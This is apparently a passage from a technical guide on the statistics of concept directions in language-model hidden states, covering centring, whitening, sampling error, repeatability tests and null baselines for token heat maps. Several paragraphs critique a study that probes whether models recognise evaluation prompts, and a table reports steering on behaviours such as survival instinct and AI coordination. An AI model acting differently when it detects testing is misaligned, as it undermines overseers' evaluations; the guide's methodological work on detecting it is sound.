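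Using the text under study as the reference is convenient because its hidden states are already available, but centring a text on its own average makes its projections add up to zero. A bus timetable would then get positive joy scores at some tokens unless all its tokens scored the same, and a birthday letter that is equally joyful throughout would score zero at every token.

Reference text of the wrong kind causes a different error. If a researcher scores chat replies after subtracting the average of encyclopedia articles, the difference between the average chat reply and the average article remains in every score. The Gemma 3 replication avoided both problems by averaging over 50 prompts that asked for the same copying task without naming a word to think about. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of 5,000 nouns and computed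 a separate average for each model, layer and type of prompt. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) compared words with images, using 100 varied words as the reference for the text and a plain grey picture as the reference for the images.

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* centred text and image states on the midpoint between the text average and the image average, so that the larger sample would not shift the centre towards its own average. The paper first scaled every state vector to length one because, in one of its models, text states were about 19 times as long as image states and would have dominated the comparison.

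The reference average should leave out tokens with massive activations. If one coordinate in a 100-token reference text is 2,557 at the first token and 0.2 at every other token, its average is about 26. Centring is meant to remove an outlier, but here it creates one at every ordinary token by changing the value from 0.2 to about −26.

Centring subtracts each coordinate's average, so it doesn't help when a coordinate varies widely around that average. Timkey and van Schijndel tested corrections by how well the cosine between two words matched human ratings of their similarity. Centring improved the match substantially in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still largely determined the cosines. A researcher can check for this problem by finding the coordinate with the largest variance after centring and calculating its share of the concept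 direction's squared length. If the share is high, a stronger correction is worth its risks.

### Stronger corrections

*Standardising* subtracts the average and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate varies equally. It worked best in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, with gains everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Their test used word vectors averaged over at least 200 sentences each, so it is only indirect evidence about single tokens. Standardising also amplifies coordinates that hardly vary. If a coordinate's standard deviation is 0.01 and its variation is pure noise, that noise gets the same weight as the variation in any other coordinate. The researcher must also re-estimate the concept direction from the standardised states, since the old direction was estimated on the original scale.

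The axes of the hidden-state space have some significance, because outlier dimensions stay at the same coordinates from text to text and RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight. Centring alone was also not enough to make cosines valid in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Brzozowski and Chung therefore go too far when they argue that the axes are too arbitrary to justify rescaling along them and that centring is enough.

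Shrinking or deleting an outlier dimension can also discard information. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the dominant coordinates in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions, but later results differ. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that removing very few outlier dimensions significantly affects performance in several modern models, and these dimensions help the models predict frequent words. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found that in models trained further on a particular task, including GPT-2 and two Pythia models, a threshold on a single outlier dimension could do the task almost as well as the full model. Nguyen and colleagues' steering test is a good way to decide whether to shrink or delete a coordinate, because it checks whether the coordinate matters for the concept in question.

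*Removing leading principal components* deletes the axes along which hidden states vary most, even if those axes don't line up with individual coordinates. One version subtracts the average hidden state and then removes the top 1% of components, or seven components when hidden states have 768 coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel found this method generally effective but sensitive to the number of components removed. In RoBERTa's final layer, removing one component worked better than removing seven. In GPT-2's final layer, no number helped much.

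If the concept is itself one of the main axes of variation, this correction deletes it. Sofroniew and colleagues reduced that risk in their work on emotions in Claude by taking the components from emotionally neutral dialogues. They kept enough of them to explain half the variance and removed those from each emotion direction:

v′ = v − (u₁ · v)u₁ − … − (u_k · v)u_k

Here u₁ to u_k are the components, each of length one. Removing them from the direction gives the same projections as removing them from every hidden state, apart from the rescaling of v′ to length one. The cosines differ because the hidden states keep their full length when only the direction is changed.

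Hollowell (2026) applied this method to Gemma 2 27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, and it removed 18% of the variance of the emotion directions. He had to generate his own neutral dialogues because the originals are unpublished, so the figure partly reflects his choice of text. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tried it on two small Qwen models in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, using 12,810 neutral comments. The cleaned directions were better at recognising emotions, but not consistently better at predicting whether a text was positive or negative. Khan and colleagues warn that the removed components may contain information about sentiment.

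The 50% threshold also has different effects in different models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that in models with very large activations, one or two components can explain 50% to 90% of the variance, while in models without them it takes hundreds. The same threshold might remove one outlier dimension from one model and hundreds of meaningful axes from another.

*Whitening* rescales the space so that hidden states vary equally in every direction, including directions that combine many coordinates. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) treats it as a choice of how to measure angles, so a whitened cosine and an ordinary one measure different things. For a centred hidden state h and a direction v, the whitened cosine is

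(h · Σ⁻¹v) / √((h · Σ⁻¹h)(v · Σ⁻¹v))

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The inverse gives little weight to directions with a lot of variation and a great deal to directions with almost none. A concept that causes much of the variation in the text therefore loses weight, and noise in a nearly constant direction gains it.

Σ is also hard to estimate. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), which uses the formula to compare two directions, estimates Σ at each layer from 600 hidden states. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, 600 samples would leave about 3,500 independent directions with no measured variance, so Σ would have no inverse. The paper adds 0.001 to every variance to make Σ invertible. A direction with a measured variance of 1 then gets a weight of about 1, while a direction with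 no measured variance gets a weight of 1,000.

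## How much does the score change if the direction is estimated again?

A concept direction comes from a limited set of examples. A different set would have given a somewhat different direction, which would change every token's score. With a few dozen examples, the scores can change enough that different words are red.

### The error in a difference of means

Imagine averaging over every text a researcher might have collected, instead of the few actually collected. Call the distance between these ideal averages, with and without the concept, D. Let T be the total variance within each class, which means the variances of all the coordinates added up. An average over n texts misses the ideal average by a random vector whose squared length is T/n on average. The difference of means contains two such errors, with a combined squared length of 2T/n. In a space with thousands of coordinates, a random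 error is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

cosine between the estimated and the true direction ≈ D / √(D² + 2T/n)

For D = 5 and T = 400, the squared error with 16 examples per class is 50, which is twice D², and the cosine is 0.58. With 256 examples per class, the squared error is about 3 and the cosine is 0.94.

With 16 examples, the estimated direction is 0.58 times the true direction plus 0.82 times a noise direction, and a token's score is the sum of its components along those two directions with the same weights. A joyful token with a component of 2 along the true direction and −1 along the noise direction scores 0.58 × 2 − 0.82 = 0.34. A token without joy, with components of 0 and 1, scores 0.82, which is higher than the joyful token's score. With 256 examples, the weights are 0.94 and 0.33, so the joyful token scores 1.55 and the other scores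 0.33, which is the correct order.

Averaging scores over a longer text doesn't remove this error, because the noise direction is the same for every token. The noise also tends to be largest in the coordinates that vary most from token to token, including outlier dimensions. Matching each text that contains the concept with one on the same topic that doesn't reduces the error, because the topic cancels within each pair.

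Nobody knows the true direction, but a researcher can estimate it twice from separate sets of examples and compare the estimates. Each estimate has its own error, so the cosine between them is about D² / (D² + 2T/n), the square of the cosine above. In the example, this cosine is 0.33 with 16 examples per class and 0.89 with 256.

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, using stories written by language models. Each range below covers all the models tested. In the last column, the agreement at 8 stories sets the ratio of T to D², and the other values are predicted from that ratio.

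| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine of two independent directions | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 | – |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | – | 0.994–0.995 | 0.98 |

The formula works well up to 128 stories and slightly underestimates stability at 500. The sample size needed depends on the concept and the model. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, directions estimated from random halves of the examples had cosines of at least 0.91 for most concepts, but 0.45 to 0.84 for emotional and spatial concepts estimated from images in two of the models.

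### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

With 8 stories per side, the directions in the table already classify new stories well, although two of them have a cosine below 0.5. This can happen because accuracy depends on the spread along one direction, while stability depends on the total spread over all of them. In the worked example with 16 examples per class, the class averages are 5 × 0.58 = 2.9 apart along the estimated direction. If the variance of 400 is spread evenly over 4,000 coordinates, the variance along any single direction is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.32. The averages are then nine standard deviations apart, so a classifier using this direction would almost never make a mistake, even though two thirds of the direction's squared length is noise.

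Real hidden states vary much less evenly, but the two measures still give different results. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, estimated sentiment directions from pleased and annoyed messages in four models, using halves of the data that had no topics in common. At the last token, the cosine between the halves' directions was 0.74–0.87 for English, 0.59–0.76 for Hausa and 0.10–0.40 for Yoruba. The lowest value, 0.10, came from a small Gemma 4 model reading Yoruba. Its two directions were nearly perpendicular, yet a classifier at the same layer was right 62.5% of the time, which is poor but above chance.

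A heat map is also a harder test than classification, which sorts whole texts like those in the training set. Tokens within one text differ in grammar, position and subject matter, and any of these differences can change a token's cosine with the noise direction.

### Bootstrap stability

A researcher with too few examples to split can use the *bootstrap*. They repeatedly draw a new sample of the same size from the existing examples, with replacement, and estimate the direction again from each sample. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this for six moral concepts, such as care versus harm, in OLMo-2 1B. Each concept had 32 training pairs of a moral sentence and a matching neutral one, and the hidden states had 2,048 coordinates. A linear classifier on these states learns 2,049 parameters from 64 examples.

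Every classifier reached 100% accuracy on test sentences at some layer, and none fell below 87.5% at any layer. The average cosine between the original direction and 200 bootstrap directions ranged from 0.74 to 0.85, depending on the concept and the layer. Reblitz-Richardson counted a direction as stable if this average was above 0.8. Nearly all the directions from layer 6 on met that threshold, but few from earlier layers did.

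That threshold is too lenient. A bootstrap sample consists of the same examples as the original, some of them repeated and others missing, so the two directions contain much of the same noise. For a difference of means estimated from pure noise, the expected bootstrap cosine is already 1/√2, or 0.71. If b is the bootstrap cosine, two directions from separate samples would have a cosine of about

2 − 1/b²

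A bootstrap cosine of 0.8 corresponds to 0.44, and the range from 0.74 to 0.85 corresponds to 0.17 to 0.62. These conversions are only rough, because the formula applies to averages, whereas Reblitz-Richardson resampled trained classifiers.

In the larger OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson also estimated the six directions by difference of means from two separate datasets, the original sentences and 30 short scenarios that other researchers had written and validated. The cosines between matching directions were only 0.07 to 0.21. Sampling error probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates, because there were only five scenarios per concept. All six cosines are positive, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as evidence that the directions reflect something in the model. That is reasonable, but the two versions of a direction share at most 4% of their squared length, so neither would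 be a safe basis for colouring individual words.

Changing the method also changes the direction, even with the same examples. Reblitz-Richardson's classifier directions and differences of means had cosines of 0.67 to 0.72 with each other. The first principal component of the pair differences, which *Representation Engineering* mostly used, had an absolute cosine of at most 0.26 with the classifier direction. With only 32 pairs, that component explained 8–11% of the variance. Said and colleagues found that the difference of means was more repeatable than the classifier direction in all 23 comparisons, which makes it the better default for small samples.

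### Changing the prompt

More examples reduce sampling error, but they can't remove a difference caused by the prompt. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, estimated directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat with seven kinds of prompt. Some included the answer, some began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some gave five worked examples, and the rest combined these. When two directions for the same behaviour came from different kinds of prompt, the cosine between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

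Sampling error doesn't explain the low values. For most behaviours, directions estimated from only ten pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the direction from the full data, whether the prompt contained the instruction alone or the instruction with worked examples. But the directions from these two kinds of prompt had cosines of at most 0.44 with each other. The direction from each kind of prompt is probably so stable partly because the same instruction precedes every question, so its wording affects the direction in the same way each time.

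Scherbakov and colleagues found far less sensitivity to wording. They presented their stories in five formats, and the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with each other. They used the same prompt for a story and its opposite, so the wording largely cancelled out, and they averaged over the tokens of the story. Braun used a single token, which was the answer in some prompts and the last token before the answer in others. A direction should depend less on wording if the prompt is the same on both sides and the average covers several tokens.

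Braun measured the effects of adding the directions to the model's hidden states, which is only partly relevant to scoring tokens. All seven kinds of prompt produced similar average steering effects, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one were usually easy to steer with the others. For individual questions, the effects agreed much less, and some were negatively correlated. Directions with similar average effects can therefore have different effects in individual cases, and a heat map shows individual cases. The cosines are more directly relevant, since they describe the same vectors that a researcher would use for scoring.

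### Removing noise with a sparse autoencoder

A researcher can also try to filter the noise out of a direction without collecting more examples. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which gives each of its directions a strength in every hidden state. They found the k strengths whose averages differed most between examples with and without the concept, and set the rest to zero. They then rebuilt the hidden states and estimated the concept direction from the rebuilt states. For a difference of means, this is the same as subtracting the contributions of all the discarded directions from the original vector.

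The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that showed the intended behaviour. The last column gives the range over four values of k, from 1,000 to 10,000 out of 131,072.

| | Original difference of means | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 38 | 36–46 |
| Refusal | 34 | 26–32 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 20–26 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 18–22 |
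| Myopic reward | 2 | 4–10 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 10–18 |

At every setting, three concepts improved and refusal got worse. Each test used 50 prompts, so one prompt changes the score by two points, and the best of four settings will look better than the original partly by chance. Filtering helped classifier directions less. For AI coordination, the gain from steering fell from 24 points to between 4 and 12. When Zhao and colleagues amplified the discarded parts, steering generally got weaker, which supports their view that those parts are mostly noise.

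None of this shows that filtered directions give better heat maps. *Representation Engineering* had already found a direction that read a concept well but barely steered the model, so a direction can be good at one and not the other. The filter also uses the same examples as the direction, so it may keep one of the 131,072 strengths because of a chance difference between the two groups. A direct test would be to filter each half of the examples separately and check whether the two directions agree better than they did without filtering. Choosing the top k from all the examples first would make the halves look more alike than they are.

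### Choosing the layer

Suppose a researcher makes a heat map at each of 32 layers and keeps the one in which the expected word is reddest. If the word's score were just noise, independent at each layer, the highest of the 32 scores would still be about two standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the actual increase is smaller, but choosing the layer this way always favours the result the researcher expects.

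One experiment in Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the direction for a moral dilemma, such as care against authority, overlaps more with the directions for its own two concepts than with those for unrelated concepts. The difference in overlap was 0.074 when each dilemma was measured at its best layer and 0.052 when averaged over all layers, so picking the best layer made the effect look about 40% larger.

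Choosing the layer with texts that play no part in the result avoids this problem. Said and colleagues chose theirs with ten topics and measured agreement on fifteen others. Scherbakov and colleagues used one layer per model for all 1,036 pairs when they measured stability, which leaves little room to tune the choice to a single concept. Very early layers are a risky choice. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) selected layers separately for different datasets. Several of its directions had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another, but one from layer 3 aligned with none of them. The other unaligned directions also came from the first seven layers.

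### A repeatability test for heat maps

The cosine between two directions doesn't determine how similar their heat maps will be. If a text's hidden states vary mostly along one axis, two directions that both lean slightly towards that axis will colour the text almost identically even if their cosine is low. If the concept hardly varies within the text, two directions with a cosine of 0.9 can disagree about every token, because most of the remaining variation is noise. The token scores need a test of their own:

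1. Fix the layer and the type of score in advance.
2. Split the examples into two halves, keeping everything with the same topic, author or speaker in the same half.
3. Estimate a direction from each half, repeating any filtering or other correction that depends on the examples.
4. Score a new text with both directions, after subtracting the same reference average from every hidden state and leaving out tokens with massive activations.
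5. Subtract each direction's average score in that text from its token scores, and correlate the two lists.
6. Repeat with many random splits, and report the average correlation and its range.

For projection scores, the formula for the direction's error extends to this correlation:

correlation ≈ D²S / (D²S + (2T/n)N)

Here n is the number of examples per class in each half, S is the variance of the text's tokens along the true direction, and N is their variance along a noise direction. With D = 5 and T = 400 again, the expected correlations are:

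| | 16 examples per class | 256 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| S is four times N | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| S equals N | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| S is a quarter of N | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The same two directions can therefore give similar patterns of token scores on a birthday letter but different patterns on a bus timetable, so the test has to use the kind of text the researcher wants to interpret.

Each of the two directions uses only half of the examples, so the correlation r between them understates how repeatable the full direction is. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), estimates the correlation between two directions that each use as many examples as the full set. For example, it turns 0.6 into 0.75. Said and colleagues apply it to the cosines between directions and warn that its assumptions may not hold for hidden states. They can fail when an outlier dimension dominates both directions, because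 the correlation can then be close to 1 or −1 depending on whether that dimension happens to have the same sign in both.

The result also depends on the choice of topics for the split. For English in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, with hidden states averaged over all tokens, the cosine was 0.47 for Said and colleagues' main choice, but the median over twenty choices was 0.72.

It also helps to check whether two estimates of a concept's direction are more similar to each other than to the direction for a related concept. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) estimated emotion directions in a speech model from separate groups of speakers. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between anger from one group and surprise from the other. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026)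 similarly compares the cosine between two different directions with the cosine between two estimates of the same direction. For a heat map, this means correlating the joy scores from one half with the surprise scores from the other. If that correlation is as high as the one between the two sets of joy scores, you can't tell from the map which emotion the scores measure.

No published study seems to report this test for token scores. Scherbakov and colleagues come closest. They measure the stability of their directions and use them to compute per-token cosines, but they report repeatability only for the directions. A high correlation would show that the scores are stable, but the direction could still be mislabeled. Said and colleagues, for example, found a highly repeatable "sentiment" direction that was almost identical to one for sentence length.

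## What should a score be compared with?

A score can be repeatable without being unusual. A token can have a cosine of 0.21 with a stable direction for aquariums and equally high cosines with stable directions for umbrellas and tax law. To judge the score, a researcher needs a *null distribution*, the spread of scores to expect when the concept plays no part. A score of 0.21 is 13 standard deviations from zero under one common null distribution, but 1.5 under a more realistic one.

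### Random directions

The simplest null distribution comes from random directions, with every direction equally likely. The squared cosines between a hidden state with d coordinates and any d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d. The average cosine is zero because a direction and its opposite are equally likely. The standard deviation is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.0156 for a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates.

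*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates that the cosine between random vectors in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.036, and treats any cosine beyond three standard deviations (0.108) as significant. The same rule would put the threshold at 0.047 in 4,096 dimensions.

The random-direction baseline of 1/√d is too easy to exceed, because researchers build concept directions from hidden states, which vary mostly along a few directions. The concept direction and the hidden states it scores therefore both lean towards those same few directions. *Axis Tour* (2024) also derives 1/√d for the cosine of two random vectors, but only if their coordinates vary independently and no single coordinate dominates the dot product. An outlier dimension violates the second condition.

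### Effective dimension

A better estimate takes the actual variation into account. Let x and y be two independent hidden states after centring, and let S be their covariance matrix. For a fixed y, the average of (x · y)² is the variance of the hidden states along y, multiplied by y's squared length. Averaging over y as well gives

average of (x · y)² = tr(S²)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average squared length of a hidden state is tr(S). If all the hidden states have about the same length, dividing gives

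average squared cosine ≈ tr(S²) / (tr S)² = 1 / d_eff

The *effective dimension*, also called the participation ratio, is d_eff = (tr S)² / tr(S²). *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) computes it for each layer of a model and describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would produce the same pattern of variances. It equals d if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the variance lies along one direction.

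Suppose 4,095 of 4,096 coordinates have a variance of 1, and the last is an outlier dimension that is 26 in half the hidden states and −26 in the other half. Its variance is 676. The trace of S is 4,771 and the trace of S² is 461,071, so this one coordinate reduces the effective dimension from 4,096 to 4,771² / 461,071, or about 49. The outlier adds 676 or −676 to every dot product between vectors whose squared length is about 4,771, so nearly every cosine is close to 0.14 or −0.14.

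An effective dimension of 50 gives a standard deviation of 1/√50 = 0.141, nine times the figure for random directions. The same spread applies to a meaningless concept direction, such as the difference between the average hidden states of two randomly chosen piles of texts. That difference is pure sampling error, with covariance 2S/n for n texts per pile. The factor 2/n appears in both the squared dot product and the squared length, so it cancels in the cosine, and using more texts doesn't bring the scores closer to zero.

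The formula is only approximate because real hidden states differ in length. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, prove that the variance of the cosine differs from 1/d_eff by at most 2κ + κ² + κ⁴, where κ is the standard deviation of the squared length divided by its average. This bound is too loose to be useful here, since at κ = 0.01 the error can already be 0.02, which is as large as the predicted variance for an effective dimension of 50. They therefore measured the spread directly. Among the vectors that language models assign to tokens before the first layer, the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 280 to 400. In later layers, the variance can be concentrated in far fewer directions. If a single component explains half the variance, as can happen in models with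 massive activations, the effective dimension can't exceed 4.

A researcher can measure the spread without a covariance matrix by taking pairs of hidden states from different texts, centring them and computing the standard deviation of their cosines. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) points out that the inverse of the variance of the cosines between centred vectors is an effective dimension.

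Centring matters here because the average otherwise dominates the pattern of variances, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes. If the average has length 10 and the token-specific parts have length 5, the effective dimension without centring is at most 125² / 100², or about 1.6.

Using the covariance matrix introduces a different error when the sample is small. *Intention Collapse* (2026) computes effective dimensions from 25 to 200 examples and checks how much they change with the sample size. With N examples, the estimate of 1/d_eff is too high by roughly 1/N, so a true effective dimension of 400 would come out as about 133 with 200 examples. The error comes from multiplying each hidden state by itself, so using only pairs of different states avoids it.

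### What each baseline rules out

Even a null distribution with the right spread leaves other explanations open. The table lists six baselines and the explanation that each one tests.

| Baseline | Explanation that a higher score rules out |
|---|---|
| Random directions | An arbitrary direction would score as high |
| Random directions with matched covariance | The direction follows the main axes of variation |
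| Directions from shuffled labels | The method would find such a direction in these examples whatever the labels |
| Directions of unrelated concepts | Any real concept would score as high at this token |
| The same direction on neutral text | This direction scores high on everything |
| The same text under a changed instruction | The words of the text are enough to produce the score |

A random direction with matched covariance is the sum of the centred hidden states in a reference set, each multiplied by its own random number from a normal distribution. Such directions vary in the same way as the hidden states but are drawn without reference to any concept.

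Shuffling the labels tests the researcher's own examples and method. The shuffled version has to repeat every step that used the labels, including any filtering. Each shuffled group should contain as many texts with the concept as without it. With 16 texts per group, an ordinary shuffle typically leaves an imbalance equal to 18% of the real difference between the averages, so the shuffled direction still contains some of the concept.

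Directions for unrelated concepts are usually a stricter baseline than directions from shuffled labels, because they represent real concepts. If all the concepts are objects and all the examples are short descriptions, concrete nouns may score somewhat higher on every direction. Shuffling the labels removes this effect along with everything else, but a direction for an unrelated concept, such as umbrellas, keeps it. A replication of the copying experiment in 14 open models used this baseline. At each layer, it plotted the range containing 95% of the cosines with unrelated concepts, whereas the original experiment compared its average at each layer with zero.

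All of these baselines replace the direction and keep the text. A researcher also needs a baseline that keeps the direction and uses neutral text. A rare name may have high cosines with many directions, which a researcher can see only by scoring it against other directions. A direction dominated by an outlier dimension may score high at every full stop, which is easiest to see in neutral text. The neutral tokens should resemble the scored token in position and type, since comparing a noun with commas would mostly measure the difference between nouns and commas.

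The closest baseline is the score on the same text under a different instruction. In the copying experiment, the model writes the same sentence whether the prompt tells it to think about a word or not to think about it. Both prompts contain the word, so neither the written tokens nor the word's presence in the prompt can explain a difference in scores. Researchers can use this baseline only when they control the prompt, and it tests the effect of the instruction, not whether the direction is labeled correctly.

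### The highest of 16,000 scores

Picking the reddest word in a heat map favours chance results, as choosing the best layer does, but the pick is made from far more scores. A text of 500 tokens scored at 32 layers has 16,000 scores. If they were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about four standard deviations above the average. That is a cosine of 0.06 by the random-direction formula, but 0.56 with an effective dimension of 50. A threshold of three standard deviations in either direction would mark about 43 scores as significant in a text unrelated to the concept.

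The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here a score would count as significant only if its p-value (the probability of a score at least this high by chance) were below 0.05/16,000, or about 0.000003. A handful of reference directions is too few to establish a p-value that small.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how fine-tuning changes a model's internal features and compared that change with the differences between four repeated runs of the same training. The change was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average difference between runs. Yet they prove that k interchangeable runs can't establish a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the effect, so the limit for four runs is 1/5. Comparing the runs in pairs gives six differences but doesn't lower this limit.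 The same limit applies to reference directions. Nineteen can give a p-value of 0.05 at best, and meeting the Bonferroni-corrected threshold would take about 320,000.

Comparing maxima needs far fewer reference directions. For each one, the researcher repeats the whole search over the same tokens and layers and records the highest score. If the concept's highest score exceeds those of all 99 reference directions, the p-value is 0.01 for the entire heat map. Because the search is the same for every direction, the method doesn't assume that the scores are independent. The researcher should estimate each reference direction from the same examples at every layer, as with the concept direction. Layers also differ in effective dimension, so the researcher should divide the scores at each layer by that layer's null standard deviation before taking the maximum. Otherwise nearly all the maxima will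 come from the layer with the widest spread.

Neighbouring tokens share context, and their scores are correlated. This affects averages as well as maxima. Suppose a researcher has 20 texts of 500 tokens each, and two tokens from the same text have scores with a correlation of 0.1. For estimating the average, the 10,000 tokens are worth only

10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.1) ≈ 196

independent ones, and the true standard error is seven times the value from the formula for independent tokens. The researcher should therefore resample whole texts, not tokens, when computing a margin of error. For the same reason, labels should be shuffled between texts and never between tokens of one text.

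### What published controls show

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used 16 pairs of prompts to estimate a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary conversation. Projection scores at the last prompt token distinguished 100 honesty-benchmark prompts from 100 real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models. Random directions gave AUROCs near 0.5 at every layer, which is the paper's evidence that the separation is specific to the learned direction.

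Random directions have an average AUROC of 0.5 by symmetry, so this average is not evidence that they fail to separate the two sets. If a direction v has an AUROC of a, then −v reverses the order of the scores and has an AUROC of 1 − a, and both directions are equally likely to be drawn. The average would be 0.5 even if every random direction separated the two sets perfectly, half of them in the right order and half in reverse.

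A concept direction's AUROC should be compared with the spread of AUROCs from random directions. A random direction picks up a little of every difference between two sets of prompts, including differences in topic and length. If D is the distance between the two sets' averages and T is the total variance within each set, a typical random direction puts the averages about D/√T standard deviations apart. With D = 5 and T = 400, that means an AUROC of about 0.57 or 0.43, depending on which set scores higher. With D = 20 and the same T, it means about 0.76 or 0.24, and about a third of random directions would give AUROCs even further from 0.5.

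The published bands show one standard deviation across ten repeats. They are narrow, but the paper is unclear about whether they show the spread of individual directions, which would make them good evidence. The figure's caption mentions one new direction per repeat, while the notes on reproducibility give each direction an index within its repeat, which suggests several per repeat. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the test prompts changed between repeats. If each repeat is an average over 100 directions, the band is a tenth as wide as the spread of single directions. With 100 prompts of each kind, sampling error alone should give single directions a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a much narrower band would have to come from averaging.

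The bands also describe one layer at a time, whereas the 0.7 is the best result over all layers. A fair comparison would take the best layer for each random direction too. If it counts an AUROC of 0.3 as equivalent to 0.7 for the learned direction, it would do the same for random directions. The paper counts the learned direction's AUROC this way for one model, Nemotron3-49B, in which the average score over all the prompt's tokens separates the prompts in reverse.

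A second control in the same paper is more informative. GPT-5.4 rated how clearly the models' answers to 1,000 benchmark prompts showed awareness of being tested, and the paper correlated these ratings with the projection scores. It then compared the learned direction's highest correlation at any layer with the highest that random directions reached in ten repeats. The learned direction did better in only two of the six models, Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). With 1,000 independent prompts, a single correlation of 0.124 would be almost four standard deviations from zero, so a researcher who ignored the search over layers and repeats would have called the random directions' correlations significant.

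Even the two successes are weak evidence. If the learned direction were no better than an eleventh random one, it would come first in one model out of eleven on average, and it would have about a 10% chance of coming first in at least two of six independent models.

In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) compared a learned direction with random directions and with shuffled labels. The data were 636 short sentences rated from −5 (despair) to 5 (compassion). For each model, Zhao fitted a linear regression and used its weights as the direction. The inputs were the vectors from four sentence-embedding models and the last token's hidden state in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The learned directions accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the total variance. Random directions accounted for 0.049% to 0.259% on average, and in every model the learned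 direction accounted for more than any of the 500 random ones.

A uniformly random direction has an average share of 1/d of the variance, where d is the number of coordinates, because the shares along d perpendicular directions add up to 100%. This explains the figures for random directions, which are 0.049% for the Qwen model (2,048 coordinates) and 0.26% for the smallest embedding model (384 coordinates). A random direction with matched covariance would have an average share of about 1/d_eff, or 2% for an effective dimension of 50. That is within the range of the learned directions, so beating 500 uniformly random directions is an easy test.

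The comparison with shuffled labels is better evidence. Directions learned from shuffled ratings captured less variance than the real ones but more than random ones. Zhao also removed each direction from the vectors and refitted the regression. In the Qwen model, the regression explained 78.1% of the variation in the ratings of new sentences before any removal, 27.3% after removing the learned direction, and 77.6% after removing a shuffled-label direction.

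Zhao then repeated the original regression with 200 sets of shuffled ratings, and none did as well as the real ratings in any of the five models. The p-value for each model is 1/201, or 0.005, the lowest that 200 shuffles can give. Zhao had chosen the layer in the Qwen model partly by how well each layer predicted the ratings, and didn't repeat that choice for the shuffled ratings. The gap between the real and shuffled results is probably too large for this to matter, but it could matter with a weaker effect. The results are for whole sentences, so they don't show that scores for single tokens would beat the same baselines.

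Significance tests for concept directions go back to Kim and colleagues' 2018 work on image classifiers. They typically trained 500 vectors for each concept, each against a different batch of random pictures. For each vector, they computed the share of a class's pictures for which a small step towards the concept raised the network's score for that class. They then used a t-test to check whether the average share differed from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses.

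The 0.5 comes from the same symmetry as the average AUROC, because reversing a vector turns a share of s into 1 − s. With 500 vectors, the test detects very small differences. If the shares have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is 4.5 standard errors from 0.5. All 500 vectors use the same concept pictures, so the test can detect a result that depends on the random pictures but not one that comes from a poor choice of concept pictures.

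### From a raw cosine to a percentile

Suppose the token "glass" in a 200-token text has a cosine of 0.21 with a direction for aquariums. The researcher fixed the layer in advance and centred the hidden states, which have 4,096 coordinates and an effective dimension of 50. All the numbers in this example are invented. The conversion takes four steps:

1. Estimate directions for 199 unrelated concepts, using the same method and the same number and kind of examples.
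2. Score "glass" with each of them. If 11 reach 0.21, then aquariums is among the top 12 of 200 directions, at the 94th percentile.
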